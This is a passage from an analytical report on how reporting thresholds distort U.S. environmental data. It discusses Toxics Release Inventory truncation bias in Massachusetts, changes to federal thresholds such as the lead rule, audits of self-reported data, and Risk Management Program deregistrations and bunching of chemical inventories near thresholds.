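| Total | 1998 | 33,026 | 41,623 | 43,495 |
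| Total | 1999 | 19,955 | 28,778 | 31,333 |
| On-site | 1991 | 17,600 | 18,870 | 19,191 |
| On-site | 1998 | 5,599 | 7,364 | 12,050 |
| On-site | 1999 | 5,117 | 6,689 | 11,966 |

The gap widens because missing releases accumulate. Only about 2 to 4 percent of the previous year's releases dropped out in any one year, but the upper bound includes the losses from all earlier years as well, while reported releases shrink. By 1999 the upper bound for on-site releases was more than twice the reported amount.

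Reported total releases fell by 53.9 percent from 1991 to 1999. Using the upper bound, the decline is only 30.9 percent. The difference of 23 percentage points is 43 percent of the reported decline. Snyder rounds this share to "roughly 40 percent". For on-site releases, the share is 47 percent.

The figure for total releases depends heavily on the years compared. Snyder left out 1990 because reported off-site releases rose sharply the next year. If the comparison starts in 1990, reported releases fall by 36.7 percent and the upper bound by 0.6 percent, so nearly the whole decline could be an artefact. The end year matters too, because reported releases fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 1999. From 1991 to 1998, they fell by 23.7 percent and the upper bound by 4.1 percent, so up to 83 percent of the decline could be an artefact. The figure for on-site releases is more reliable because it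 varies much less, from 43 to 47 percent across the same three periods. Even with the upper bound, on-site releases fell by 43 percent from 1990 to 1999.

In the projection, by contrast, missing reports account for about 32 percent of the decline in total releases from 1991 to 1999, but only 9 percent of the decline in on-site releases. If plants below the threshold were cutting their on-site pollution as fast as other plants, the inventory's trend for on-site releases was nearly right.

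Snyder also tested how much the results depended on the logit. She raised the probability needed to count a case as "below the threshold" from 50 to 75 percent, and then used only the cases in which the facility itself had said it was below the threshold. The table shows the largest share of the 1991–1999 decline that missing reports could explain.

| Cases counted as below the threshold | Total releases | On-site releases |
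|---|---|---|
| Answers, plus predictions over 50% | 42.7% | 46.9% |
| Answers, plus predictions over 75% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The 15 to 17 percent in the last row assumes that none of the 2,482 unanswered cases involved a chemical still in use, so it isn't a cautious best estimate. If the facilities that didn't answer were like the third that did, the estimate would roughly triple, back to around 45 percent. But every row also assumes that releases continued unchanged below the threshold. They may have fallen along with use, and if they stopped altogether, the true share is zero.

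Actual releases could also exceed the upper bound, because a plant may release more of a chemical after it stops reporting, and some plants use a chemical below the threshold every year and never report it. Snyder's estimates all begin at the same point in the starting year, but Beierle argued that a real worst case would include some of these unreported releases in that year.

### Mistakes in ranking facilities

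Newspapers, campaigners and regulators also use the inventory to compare facilities, and the threshold may do more damage to these comparisons. Snyder sorted facilities into four groups each year by their reported releases, then again using the upper bound. She likened the groups to grades, from "excellent" for the lowest releases to "poor" for the highest.

When she added the missing releases, 66 percent of the facilities graded "excellent" for total releases lost that grade, while only 24 percent of those graded "poor" moved to a better one. A facility that reports very large releases usually stays near the top of the list even if it has other releases it didn't report, but one that reports almost none can move a long way if it has dropped a single chemical from its reports. When she used only the facilities' own answers, 33 percent of the "excellent" grades and 7 percent of the "poor"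 ones were wrong. An agency will therefore make fewer mistakes if it uses the rankings to find the worst polluters than if it uses them to give awards.

Snyder estimates that, overall, rankings could be wrong 45 percent of the time, or 25 percent with answers only. The 45 percent appears to be a mistake. Her table for total releases contains 6,590 rankings, each for one facility in one year, and the facility stays in the same group in 2,950 of them. That is 45 percent, so 55 percent change group. Her figure for on-site releases has the same problem, because 43 percent stay and 57 percent change. The error rates for the "excellent" and "poor" groups are correct, and the 25 percent is consistent with them.

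The mistake makes the problem look smaller than her method implies, but another feature of the table makes it look larger. The "excellent" group should hold a quarter of the 6,590 rankings but holds 3,077, nearly half, probably because many facilities were tied at zero, including some that had stopped reporting altogether. A newspaper that ranks only the facilities in that year's inventory would not have graded the ones that had stopped reporting.

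The two main figures have stayed the same since 2004. Stavins and Miller give 40 and 45 percent, and the abstract of Bennear's 2008 article gives "up to 40%" and "up to 45%".

### Were managers avoiding the threshold?

Bennear's wording changed between versions. The title of the June 2005 version, *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds*, implies deliberate avoidance, and Stavins and Miller also describe the results as strategic. In the 2008 abstract, Bennear writes of "errors in inference", which fits the evidence better. Missing releases distort the data in the same way whether or not a manager meant to avoid reporting.

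The strongest statistical hint of avoidance is that facilities close to the threshold were more likely to have stopped reporting because they fell below it, but this would happen even if plants ignored the threshold. Suppose they do, their use varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 percent, and 3 percent of them give up the chemical each year. A plant that averages 11,000 pounds will fall below the 10,000-pound threshold in about 27 percent of years, while one that averages 20,000 will almost never do so. If a plant stops reporting, the chance that it still uses the chemical is about 90 percent if it averages 11,000 pounds and about 1 percent if it averages 20,000. A logit on these plants would find a strong effect of distance from the threshold even though none of them were trying to avoid it.

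Some of the real facilities do seem to have drifted back and forth across the threshold. In 379 cases, a tenth of the total, reporting stopped and later resumed. A manager determined to stay out of the program would presumably have prevented most of these returns. Massachusetts still sees enough of this movement to warn companies about it. Its training slides for the 2024 reporting year tell them to recheck any chemical they had previously cut to below the threshold.

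The study also does not show a density spike just below the threshold, because Snyder did not know how much each facility used after it stopped reporting. The 844 facilities that answered "below the threshold" could have been bunched mostly at 9,500 or 9,900 pounds or spread evenly from zero to 10,000, and their answers on the form would have been the same.

The Massachusetts records would support better tests than this, because they include use above the threshold. A researcher could look for missing mass between 10,000 and, say, 12,000 pounds. They could also check whether plants fall below 10,000 pounds more often than similar plants fall below 15,000 or 20,000, where nothing changes for a plant that already reports another chemical. Data for every year from 1990 to 2017 can be downloaded, according to MassDEP's *2017 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release*. Snyder's paper includes neither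 test, because she was asking how much the threshold distorts the inventory.

A plant that deliberately cuts its chemical use to avoid reporting may still reduce risk to the public. Snyder argues that using less of a chemical isn't necessarily an environmental improvement, because releases may stay the same. Beierle replied that lower use can also mean fewer dangerous shipments and a smaller risk of accidents at the plant, and that managers who reported a drop in use were doing "exactly what the state program had encouraged them to do". Cutting use from 30,000 pounds to 9,000 may provide a real public benefit, but cutting it from 10,100 to 9,900 probably doesn't. Snyder's data include the starting quantities but not the final ones, so they don't show how much each plant cut.

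### From Massachusetts to the rest of the country

Snyder warns against applying her percentages to the national inventory. Massachusetts facilities released an average of 22,971 pounds in the 1990s, compared with 166,368 pounds for facilities elsewhere. The whole distribution was lower in Massachusetts, so a few giant plants in other states don't fully explain the gap. Releases are the only federal data she could have used to predict which facilities had fallen below the threshold and how much they still released. Because releases differed so much, a model fitted in Massachusetts might give badly wrong answers in Texas or Ohio.

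The national bias could be larger or smaller than the bias in Massachusetts. The federal thresholds are effectively higher because the TRI keeps its three totals separate, which suggests a larger national bias. But Massachusetts gave its facilities additional reasons to cut their use, and because those facilities were smaller polluters, more of them may have started close to the threshold. Both differences suggest that facilities elsewhere in the country would fall below the threshold less often.

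Snyder's best evidence that the national inventory also misses substantial releases comes from outside Massachusetts. In 2001, EPA lowered the reporting threshold for lead, and thousands more facilities began to report.

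## What happened when the Toxics Release Inventory thresholds moved

The lead rule was one of several changes to the TRI's thresholds. Each change works as a natural experiment, because facilities start or stop reporting for a reason unrelated to their production.

| Reports for | Change |
|---|---|
| 1987 | First reports, with a threshold of 75,000 pounds manufactured or processed |
| 1988 | Threshold falls to 50,000 pounds |
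| 1989 | Threshold falls to 25,000 pounds |
| 2000 | Threshold for mercury falls to 10 pounds, and for some other persistent chemicals to 10 or 100 |
| 2001 | Threshold for lead falls to 100 pounds |
| 2006 | Limit for using the short form rises from 500 to 5,000 pounds of waste |
| 2008 | Short-form limit returns to 500 pounds |
| 2020 | First PFAS join the list, with a threshold of 100 pounds |

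The inventory doesn't record how much of a chemical a facility uses, so none of these changes shows bunching directly. They mostly show how much went unreported under an old threshold. For PFAS, even that can't be measured, because there are no earlier reports under a higher threshold to compare with.

### The first three years

Congress wrote the first three steps into the 1986 act, and they applied to manufacturing and processing. The threshold for other uses was 10,000 pounds from the start. *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, 2018), a study of home prices near polluting plants, lists the three steps.

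Because the schedule was public, a plant that processed 60,000 pounds in 1987 knew that cutting to 50,000 would avoid the 1988 report, but that it would have to cut to 25,000 to avoid the next one. Managers therefore had little reason to stop just below the first two thresholds and more reason to stop just below the third. With data on pounds processed, a cluster just below 25,000 and none just below 50,000 would have been good evidence of avoidance.

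The steps also affect the inventory's main trend. In its *2001 Toxics Release Inventory Executive Summary* (2018), EPA measures the decline in manufacturers' releases from 1988 and says it counts only chemicals whose reporting threshold stayed the same throughout. But the threshold for manufacturing and processing was still 50,000 pounds in 1988. A plant that processed 30,000 pounds every year would be missing from the 1988 total but included in later ones. This makes the decline look smaller than it was, the opposite of the bias Snyder found in Massachusetts.

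EPA was more careful with the later changes. It left the persistent chemicals out of its 1998–2001 trends because their thresholds had changed, as its *2001 Toxics Release Inventory Data Release Questions and Answers* (2003) explains. This keeps a rule change from looking like a change in pollution, but it doesn't help when a plant slips below a threshold that hasn't changed.

### What the lead rule revealed

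EPA published its final rule, *Lead and Lead Compounds; Lowering of Reporting Thresholds* (2001), on January 17 and applied it to the whole year. Companies had known about the proposal since 1999 but had little time to respond to the final version. The first reports should therefore show facilities roughly as they were under the old threshold. The lower threshold did not apply to lead in stainless steel, brass or bronze.

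The national figures below come from an announcement by EPA, and the California figures from the Los Angeles Times (2003).

| | 2000 | 2001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reports, United States | 1,997 | 8,561 | 329% |
| Lead releases, United States (million lb) | 387.7 | 443.0 | 14% |
| Facilities reporting lead, California | 107 | 600 | 461% |
| Lead releases, California (million lb) | 5.0 | 7.3 | 46% |

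Another EPA announcement gives 374 million pounds for 2000, which makes the national increase 69 million pounds, or 18 percent. Facilities can correct their reports for earlier years, which may explain the difference.

The number of reports more than quadrupled, but the pounds of lead reported as released rose by less than a fifth. In 2000 the average report covered about 194,000 pounds. If the whole increase came from the 6,564 additional reports, those reports averaged between 8,400 and 10,500 pounds each. On these figures, the old threshold had excluded most of the facilities that handled lead but only 12 to 16 percent of the 2001 release total.

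That share could be too high or too low, because facilities that already reported lead may also have changed how much they released. National releases of all chemicals fell by 13 percent that year, according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster. If the existing lead reporters had cut their releases by 10 percent, the new ones would have contributed about 94 million pounds, or 21 percent of the 2001 total.

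However, the lead rule also ended an exemption for low concentrations, so some existing reporters had to count lead they had been allowed to ignore. This probably mattered most for mines, which move enormous amounts of rock containing a little lead. EPA identified Alaska's metal industry as a significant source of the newly reported lead, and a few big mines could explain much of the increase. Matching each facility's reports for the two years would separate new reporters from existing ones.

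None of this shows how many facilities had been aiming to stay below the old threshold. Suppose that none had, and that all 6,564 additional reports came from plants using between 100 and 10,000 pounds, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 150 of those plants would have used between 9,000 and 10,000 pounds. If another 150 plants had cut their use to get into that range, there would have been 6,714 additional reports, and no one could have predicted the total accurately enough to notice the difference.

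The new threshold may also have caused some avoidance. Snyder cites an EPA estimate that the lead change would cost $80 million in the first year, or about $12,200 per additional report, although some of that money presumably paid for calculations at plants that turned out to have less than 100 pounds. A plant with 110 pounds of lead would have had good reason to cut ten, but many plants couldn't because the lead was a trace element in their coal or ore. Reporting also costs less once a plant has learned the system. *It is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory* (Dudley 2004) cites EPA estimates that the 1999 rule on persistent chemicals would cost industry $145 million in the first year and $80 million a year after that.

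### Facilities that dropped out and came back

At the 2004 workshop where Snyder presented her Massachusetts results, John Dombrowski of EPA suggested that the lower thresholds would be better used to study facilities that had reported a persistent chemical, stopped, and then had to report it again when the threshold fell. If one of these facilities still used less than the old threshold, it was using between 100 and 25,000 pounds, or between 10 and 25,000 for chemicals such as mercury. Its new report would show how much a facility in that range releases.

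This would test Snyder's assumptions about missing releases. Suppose a plant released 800 pounds of lead in its last report before dropping out. If it returned in 2001 with 790 pounds, her upper bound would be nearly right for that plant, and if it returned with 50, her lower bound would be closer. The test wouldn't be perfect, because the plant may have changed between the two reports. But these facilities came back because the rule changed, while those in Snyder's own check came back because their use had grown.

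Dombrowski's comparison would still not show how close the plants had been to the old threshold. The Massachusetts reports could, because they do include pounds used. Since the state's basic thresholds match the TRI's, its 2001 reports should cover lead users on both sides of 10,000 pounds. A cluster between 9,000 and 10,000 pounds would be visible bunching left over from the old threshold. If the cluster faded over the next few years, that would strengthen the case that the threshold had caused it. The main problem is that a single state may have too few lead users near 10,000 pounds for a cluster to stand out.

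### What newly covered facilities did next

In *The Effectiveness of Information Disclosure*, Bennear, Baker and colleagues (2008) used the lower thresholds to study whether facilities pollute less once they have to report. They presented the work at an EPA workshop and marked the results as preliminary.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the trend at newly covered facilities with the trend at facilities that were already reporting. In logarithms, the estimated effect is

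(ln *R*ₙ,later − ln *R*ₙ,first) − (ln *R*ₒ,later − ln *R*ₒ,first)

where *R* is pounds released, *n* stands for new reporters, *o* for old ones, and "first" is the first year in which the new facilities reported. A negative number means that the new reporters cut their releases faster. The comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

Bennear and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for mercury. For lead, the effect was often significant but positive, meaning that releases from new reporters rose relative to those from old ones. Large and small lead users may have been following different trends, so Bennear and colleagues also looked at facilities that already reported other chemicals and compared the newly reported metal with those chemicals. The effect was again often significant and positive. There was also little sign of improvement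 after an earlier expansion of the chemical list in 1995, apart from small reductions in a couple of industries.

Newly covered facilities may have responded to the rule in ways that the estimates miss. The first report is the earliest data point, so the method misses any cuts that a plant made before or during that first year, as Bennear and colleagues acknowledge. The later years are also affected, because plants that fall below the threshold can stop reporting. Suppose two plants each release 20 pounds of lead in 2001. One then cuts its use from 150 pounds to 90, below the 100-pound threshold, and stops reporting. The other grows and releases 21 pounds. The inventory now contains only the second plant, so a researcher who follows the remaining reports will find a 5 percent increase. This error affects new reporters more than old ones, because far more of them use close to 100 pounds. If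 some plants deliberately cut their use to get below the new threshold, that could help explain why the estimates were positive. Bennear and colleagues listed firms' strategic responses as a subject for future work.

Newly covered facilities seem to have had something to lose from publicity. Moulton and colleagues studied an expansion of the TRI to new industries, such as coal and oil power plants, whose first data came out in 2000. They found that home prices fell within a few miles of the most toxic plants, even though people could already see the smokestacks. Moulton and colleagues also cite Ralph Mastromonaco's finding that home values in California fell after the later expansion that included the lead threshold.

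### Two thresholds with better data

In 2004 EPA was already considering changes in the other direction, to reduce the burden on companies. It decided to let more facilities use Form A, a short form that omits the pounds of waste. In 2001, facilities had used it for 12,295 of their 95,513 reports. According to Logomasini's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2010), a briefing from a free-market think tank, EPA expected the higher limit of 5,000 pounds to save 165,000 hours of work and keep 99 percent of releases on the long form. The final rule, which EPA completed in December 2006, also required that a facility release no more than 2,000 of the 5,000 pounds. Congress reversed the change in March 2009, starting with the reports for 2008.

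*Stolen Inventory*, by the campaign group EWG, estimates that the proposal would let 274 facilities in California stop giving details of 595,422 pounds of chemicals a year, an average of about 2,200 pounds each. The two sides' figures are compatible because, as with lead, a threshold can affect many facilities but only a small share of the pounds.

This episode is useful for studying bunching because the limit moved up and then back. In 2005, facilities with more than 500 pounds of waste had to give the amount, so the reports cover both sides of 5,000 pounds before that became the limit. In 2007 and 2008, a facility just above 5,000 pounds had a reason to trim its waste, because it expected that doing so would qualify it for the short form. That incentive disappeared only in 2009. Congress restored the old limit after 2008 had ended, so facilities that had trimmed their waste to just under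 5,000 pounds still had to give the amount for that year, and the reports should show any cluster there. Suppose 100 facilities had between 5,000 and 6,000 pounds in 2005, 80 in each of 2007 and 2008, and 100 again in 2009. The missing 20 would be strong evidence of avoidance, because the expected number would come from real years without the 5,000-pound limit instead of from a fitted curve.

Facilities probably respond only slightly, however. A facility that qualifies for the short form saves some hours of work and keeps its numbers private, but it stays in the program and still appears in the inventory under the chemical's name. No bunching at 5,000 pounds would therefore be weak evidence about the main thresholds, where facilities have more to gain by staying below.

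The ten-employee threshold has higher stakes because a plant below it is exempt for every chemical. The data are also better, since tax and census records count workers at plants of every size. A researcher could compare the number of plants with nine and ten workers, both in industries that the TRI covers and in industries it doesn't. An excess of nine-worker plants in only the covered industries would suggest that plants were avoiding the threshold. The uncovered industries are needed for comparison because ten is a round number and other rules change near it. For instance, employers with ten or fewer workers are exempt from most federal injury record-keeping.

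But the TRI's employee threshold is 20,000 hours of work a year, and payroll records usually count people. A plant at 20,400 hours could get below the threshold by cutting a fifth of one full-time job, and its headcount might not change. Plants that want to avoid reporting may also find it easier to use less of a chemical than to do without a worker. A smooth distribution of headcounts around ten employees would therefore be weak evidence that plants weren't avoiding the TRI.

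### Whether the reported pounds are true

All of these comparisons depend on numbers that facilities calculate themselves, often from engineering estimates. Dudley, a critic of the TRI at the Mercatus Center, describes two EPA reviews that checked reports against site visits. The first found that 16 percent of the releases reported for 1987 were wrong by a factor of more than ten. The errors largely cancelled out in the national total, which EPA considered surprisingly accurate. Dudley reads the second review, for 1994 and 1995, as showing that accuracy had not improved much.

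Reported changes over time are harder to trust than totals. According to EPA figures cited by Dudley, new estimation methods and "other factors" accounted for 82 percent of the reported increases between 1989 and 1990 and 67 percent of the decreases. She also notes that when EPA told facilities to count only the ammonia in ammonium sulfate, instead of the whole compound, reported releases fell by 586.7 million pounds, even though actual ammonia releases rose by an estimated 40 million.

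De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. The monitors didn't always record reductions that matched the large drops in the reports. Moulton and colleagues reverse this result, describing the reported drops as smaller than the measured ones.

False reporting could explain the gap, but so could truncation. If a plant's use of a chemical falls from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its emissions disappear from the TRI, but a nearby monitor still detects them. Monitors also detect pollution from traffic and from small plants that never had to report.

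De Marchi and Hamilton's second test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many kinds of data that span several orders of magnitude. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30 percent should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who invent or guess numbers tend to miss this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit it, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test can't distinguish a lie from a lazy estimate. Before 2001, for example, a facility could report a small release of lead as a range, such as 11 to 499 pounds, and converting every such answer to the same midpoint would distort the digits without any dishonesty.

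In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahren, Iverson and colleagues applied Benford's law to lead reports before and after the 2001 rule and found a significant improvement, which they attribute to the rule. But the rule also brought in thousands of smaller facilities and ended reporting in ranges, so the digits could have fit Benford's law better even if the older reporters were no more careful than before.

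More recent audits have also found data of mixed quality. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported in *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) that the data behind the agency's annual analysis were 99 percent complete, and it credited EPA's efforts to chase late reporters. A year earlier, the same office had warned in *Certain Toxic Release Inventory Data Disclosed to the Public Are Inaccurate* (2019) that the published figures for releases from public sewage works were wrong.

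These checks all concern releases, not the quantities that decide whether a facility must report. A plant that processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical but records 24,000 files no report, so there are no digits to test.

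## Chemical inventories around the Risk Management Program thresholds

Bunching at the RMP thresholds would mean that unusually many plants hold amounts just under them, such as 9,900 pounds of ammonia or 2,400 pounds of chlorine. No published study appears to have counted such plants. The evidence is indirect and comes from the reasons facilities give EPA for leaving the program and from trade publications that openly advise plants on how to stay out of it.

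### How a facility leaves the program

According to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*, a facility that no longer holds more than the threshold quantity in its only covered process must deregister within six months, with a letter signed by the owner giving the date the rule stopped applying. If the facility has another covered process, it revises its plan and stays in the program. A food plant with two covered refrigeration systems could therefore cut one from 11,000 pounds of ammonia to 9,900 without adding to the count of deregistrations.

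The records also miss plants that cut their stocks before they had to file, because those plants never had a registration to cancel. EPA published the thresholds in 1994, but the first plans weren't due until June 1999. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007), a study by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in cooperation with EPA, reports that companies spent between 200 and nearly 3,000 hours on the data for those first plans. A plant that had already done this work had less to gain by leaving, so managers who wanted to avoid the program had the most reason to act before 1999.

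Some facilities also leave the program without telling EPA. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists four reasons why a facility might not have updated its plan: it may be breaking the rule, have closed, have dropped below the threshold without informing EPA, or fall under a 1999 law that exempted some fuels. EPA couldn't tell from its data which reason applied. In another memorandum, the Service notes that facilities register and deregister as their quantities move above and below the thresholds, so a deregistration isn't always permanent.

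### The reasons facilities gave

Kleindorfer and colleagues compared the first two rounds of plans and found that the number of facilities filing fell from 15,145 in 1999–2000 to 12,065 in 2004–2005. Of the facilities that filed in the first round, 2,978 had deregistered by the end of 2005, and 1,165 had neither deregistered nor filed again.

On May 24, 2004, EPA began asking facilities to choose one of four reasons for deregistering, and 1,387 facilities had answered by the end of 2005.

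| Reason for deregistering | Facilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No longer uses any regulated substance | 530 | 38.2% |
| Closed | 383 | 27.6% |
| Cut all regulated substances below the thresholds | 273 | 19.7% |
| Other | 201 | 14.5% |

The 273 facilities in the third row reported that they had held more than the threshold quantity and now held less, which makes them the closest thing to a record of plants crossing an RMP threshold. But EPA didn't ask how far below the threshold they were, so an ammonia plant in this group could have been holding 9,900 pounds or 500.

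Another 1,591 facilities deregistered before EPA asked for a reason. If the same share of them had cut their stocks, the total would be about 590, or 4 percent of the facilities in the first round. That estimate may be too high, because the 1,591 included propane businesses that left after Congress exempted them in 1999.

Kleindorfer and colleagues conclude that owners wanted to reduce their regulatory burden and did so "in large part" by cutting inventories or diluting chemicals. Their figures support this only partly, since nearly twice as many facilities said they had stopped using regulated substances altogether. Some of those facilities may have diluted their ammonia until it no longer counted as a regulated substance. As in Massachusetts, the answers also describe results without giving motives. A water works that gave up chlorine gas in 2002 may have done so more out of concern about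 terrorism than to avoid paperwork.

The reasons varied a great deal by industry.

| Industry | No longer uses | Closed | Below thresholds | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm supply wholesalers | 130 | 151 | 28 | 34 |
| Sewage treatment | 110 | 9 | 48 | 27 |
| Water supply | 104 | 10 | 56 | 19 |
| Bottled-gas dealers | 9 | 5 | 22 | 9 |
| Refrigerated warehouses | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

Only 8 percent of the farm suppliers had cut their stocks below the thresholds, compared with 27 percent of the water and sewage works. The theory of notches would predict this difference. A water works can disinfect with bleach or ultraviolet light, or keep less chlorine on hand, while a dealer who sells ammonia by the truckload can't do much business with 10,000 pounds. The high share among bottled-gas dealers is harder to interpret because of the propane exemption.

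The number of facilities that filed plans for chlorine fell by 28 percent between the two rounds, from 4,437 to 3,193, while the number for ammonia fell by 15 percent, from 8,113 to 6,876. This also suggests chlorine users found it easier to leave the program.

A plant could even leave the program without changing its stock. Managers told the Wharton team that when they filed in 1999–2000, they hadn't known how to calculate the largest amount in a process, and some weren't sure whether to count connected vessels such as railroad tank cars. A plant that counted a connected vessel in its first plan and later decided it shouldn't have might deregister with as much chlorine as before. Kleindorfer and colleagues therefore warn against treating the drop in filings as a drop in the chemicals themselves.

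### The fall in reported ammonia

SAFTENG's *How things have changed in the world of RMP Risks… Anhydrous Ammonia*, an article on a safety consultant's website, counts 631 fewer ammonia processes and 77,980,065 fewer pounds of ammonia in the RMP database in 2017 than in 2011. EPA doesn't seem to have published a matching count, and the article doesn't list the processes that disappeared.

Most of the missing pounds can't have come from plants near the threshold. The fall averages nearly 124,000 pounds per lost process, more than twelve times the 10,000-pound threshold. If all 631 processes had belonged to plants that cut their ammonia from 11,000 pounds to 9,900, the database would have lost 6.9 million pounds, less than a tenth of the reported fall. The amount of ammonia in the country would have fallen by only 0.7 million pounds, because each plant would have kept 9,900 pounds that no longer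 appeared in the database. Threshold avoidance could therefore explain much of the fall in the number of processes, but hardly any of the fall in pounds.

SAFTENG's author guesses that one or two giant refrigerated storage tanks going out of service could account for the missing pounds. The author also skimmed the list of deregistered ammonia sites and saw mostly fertilizer distributors. Some of these may have reacted to a 2015 memo in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) narrowed its definition of a "retail" facility. Retailers are exempt from OSHA's process safety rule, so the change threatened to bring many fertilizer dealers under it. A court later ruled against OSHA, but some dealers may have stopped handling ammonia by then. Mergers, substitution and corrected reports are other possible explanations.

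The figure of 631 is net of any new processes that started during those years. A list of the lost processes, with the last quantity each plant reported, would help explain the losses. Avoidance would be a plausible explanation if most of those processes had held between 10,000 and 12,000 pounds, but not if most had held 50,000.

### Advice for plants near a threshold

Published compliance advice is more explicit about motives. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication for safety managers, suggests that a plant close to an RMP threshold could redesign its process to use less of the chemical, move a tank away from another process, or choose a smaller tank before a plan is due. If these options cost too much, the plant can ask its state to write a limit into an operating permit. Regulators must be able to enforce the limit, so the plant must keep records such as weekly logs and a receipt for every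 addition to the tank.

These methods have different effects on the hazard. If a plant moves two ammonia tanks far enough apart to count as separate processes, the site has as much ammonia as before, but one accident is less likely to release all of it. A permit limit might change nothing physically if the plant already kept its large tank partly empty.

The advice is good evidence that staying under a threshold is familiar and legal, but it doesn't show how many plants do so. Permits could be more informative because they contain written limits. If a state's files contained permits that capped ammonia at 9,900 pounds, a researcher would know what limit each plant had accepted and, most likely, why.

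### One-ton containers

Chlorine is harder to study than ammonia because its standard "one-ton" container holds 2,000 pounds, so a cluster of facilities just below the 2,500-pound threshold does not necessarily mean they are avoiding the program.

Suppose that 300 water plants use these containers, and that without a threshold 120 would keep one full container and 180 would keep two. The data would show a spike at 2,000 pounds, another at 4,000, and nothing in between. If the threshold led 40 plants to give up their second container, there would be 160 plants at 2,000 pounds and 140 at 4,000. A researcher who saw only those numbers couldn't tell whether 40 plants had responded, or 100, or none. Fitting a smooth curve wouldn't help, because the distribution wouldn't be smooth even without the threshold. The researcher would need to know how many plants kept one container before 1994.

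Delivery records could also help. A plant normally wants a full container ready before the old one runs out. To stay within 2,500 pounds, it can have no more than 500 pounds left in the old container when the new one arrives. A plant that uses 20 pounds a day has 25 days to take the delivery, but one that uses 100 pounds a day has only five, and a late truck could leave the town without disinfectant. If a busy plant still took every delivery within that window, the timing would be hard to explain without the threshold.

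Smaller cylinders would provide a better test. Many small water systems buy chlorine in 150-pound cylinders. Sixteen of these hold 2,400 pounds and seventeen hold 2,550. Plants have little other reason to favor sixteen, so a cluster of plants with sixteen cylinders and a shortage with seventeen or eighteen would be strong evidence that plants are avoiding the threshold.

OSHA's rule also complicates the comparison, because its chlorine threshold is 1,500 pounds. A private company that cuts its stock from two one-ton containers to one gets out of the RMP but not OSHA's rule, so it gains less than it would if the RMP were the only rule.

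### State records for ammonia

Ammonia avoids most of these problems. The amount in a refrigeration system depends mainly on its design, so it can take almost any value. An EPA enforcement document in SAFTENG's *EPA RMP Citations @ prepared foods processing plant* confirms that OSHA and EPA use the same 10,000-pound threshold for anhydrous ammonia. A plant just above that amount can therefore avoid both agencies' rules by holding slightly less. This should make any bunching easier to find, although a researcher couldn't attribute it to the RMP alone.

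The data to test for bunching may already exist in Tier II reports, the annual inventories that facilities send their state under the same 1986 act that created the TRI. The Tier II reporting threshold for ammonia is only 500 pounds, so the reports should include plants with 9,900 pounds as well as plants with 11,000. A researcher could plot the whole distribution, or look up facilities that had deregistered and see how much they held the following year. If plants that had held 11,000 pounds mostly reported 9,500 to 9,999, that would show bunching directly. If they reported 3,000, the threshold might still have influenced them, but they would have cut their stocks by much more than they needed to get below it.

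The state reports have weaknesses too. Some give only a broad range, which may not distinguish a plant with 5,100 pounds from one with 9,900. They also cover whole sites, while the RMP threshold applies to each process, so a site total can hide a smaller system. For example, EPA describes a settlement involving Jasper Wyman, a blueberry processor in Maine, which faced allegations under the RMP and also over a separate refrigeration system with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia.

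The reported quantities may also be wrong. The prepared-foods plant in the enforcement document reported 21,000 pounds of ammonia in its 2020 risk management plan and 38,946 pounds in its 2023 state report. It may have expanded or counted differently. A counting error of the same proportion could make a plant with 9,900 pounds appear to have more than 18,000.

### Whether a smaller stock is safer

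Kleindorfer and colleagues treat deregistration as a sign that the rule works. They note that 803 of the 1,387 facilities that gave a reason for deregistering, or 58 percent, had either stopped using regulated substances or cut their stocks below the thresholds. One purpose of the RMP is to make accidents less severe, and a plant that stores less of a chemical has less to release. The argument is most convincing for the 530 of these facilities that no longer used any regulated substance. Its strength for the other 273 depends on how much they cut their stocks.

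Under the Risk Management Program rule, a plant's worst-case scenario is the release of everything in its largest vessel. A waterworks that goes from two one-ton chlorine containers to one halves its stock, but its worst case is still 2,000 pounds. Two containers could fail together in a fire, so the scenario may understate the benefit of removing one. EPA asked for comments in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2014) on how to set the worst case for many small vessels in one place.

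The main argument against smaller stocks is that they require more deliveries. If a plant uses *U* pounds a year and receives *S* pounds at a time, a simple estimate of the expected harm each year is

*H* = *aS* + *d*(*U*/*S*)

where *a* is the expected yearly harm from each pound in storage and *d* is the expected harm from each delivery. A smaller *S* reduces the first term and increases the second.

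In an invented example, a plant uses 24,000 pounds of chlorine a year and *a* is 50 cents. The plant needs six deliveries a year if it receives two one-ton containers at a time, and twelve if it receives one.

| Expected harm per delivery | Two containers at a time | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,600 a year | $2,200 a year |
| $300 | $3,800 a year | $4,600 a year |

The smaller stock is safer if a delivery causes less than about $167 of expected harm, though the real figure would vary from plant to plant. Workers connect twelve containers a year in both cases, so the additional risk is mainly on the road and during unloading. One more stop adds little risk if the supplier's truck already passes the plant every week, but a special trip through a city could cancel out the benefit of the smaller stock.

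Some of the chlorine may also be stored elsewhere, such as at a supplier's depot. Kleindorfer and colleagues found that stocks, measured relative to the thresholds, rose on average at the 10,446 facilities that filed in both rounds and stayed registered. Small users moving their stocks to larger sites could explain this rise, but so could ordinary growth. A depot may have better safety equipment than a small water works, or it may be closer to people's homes.

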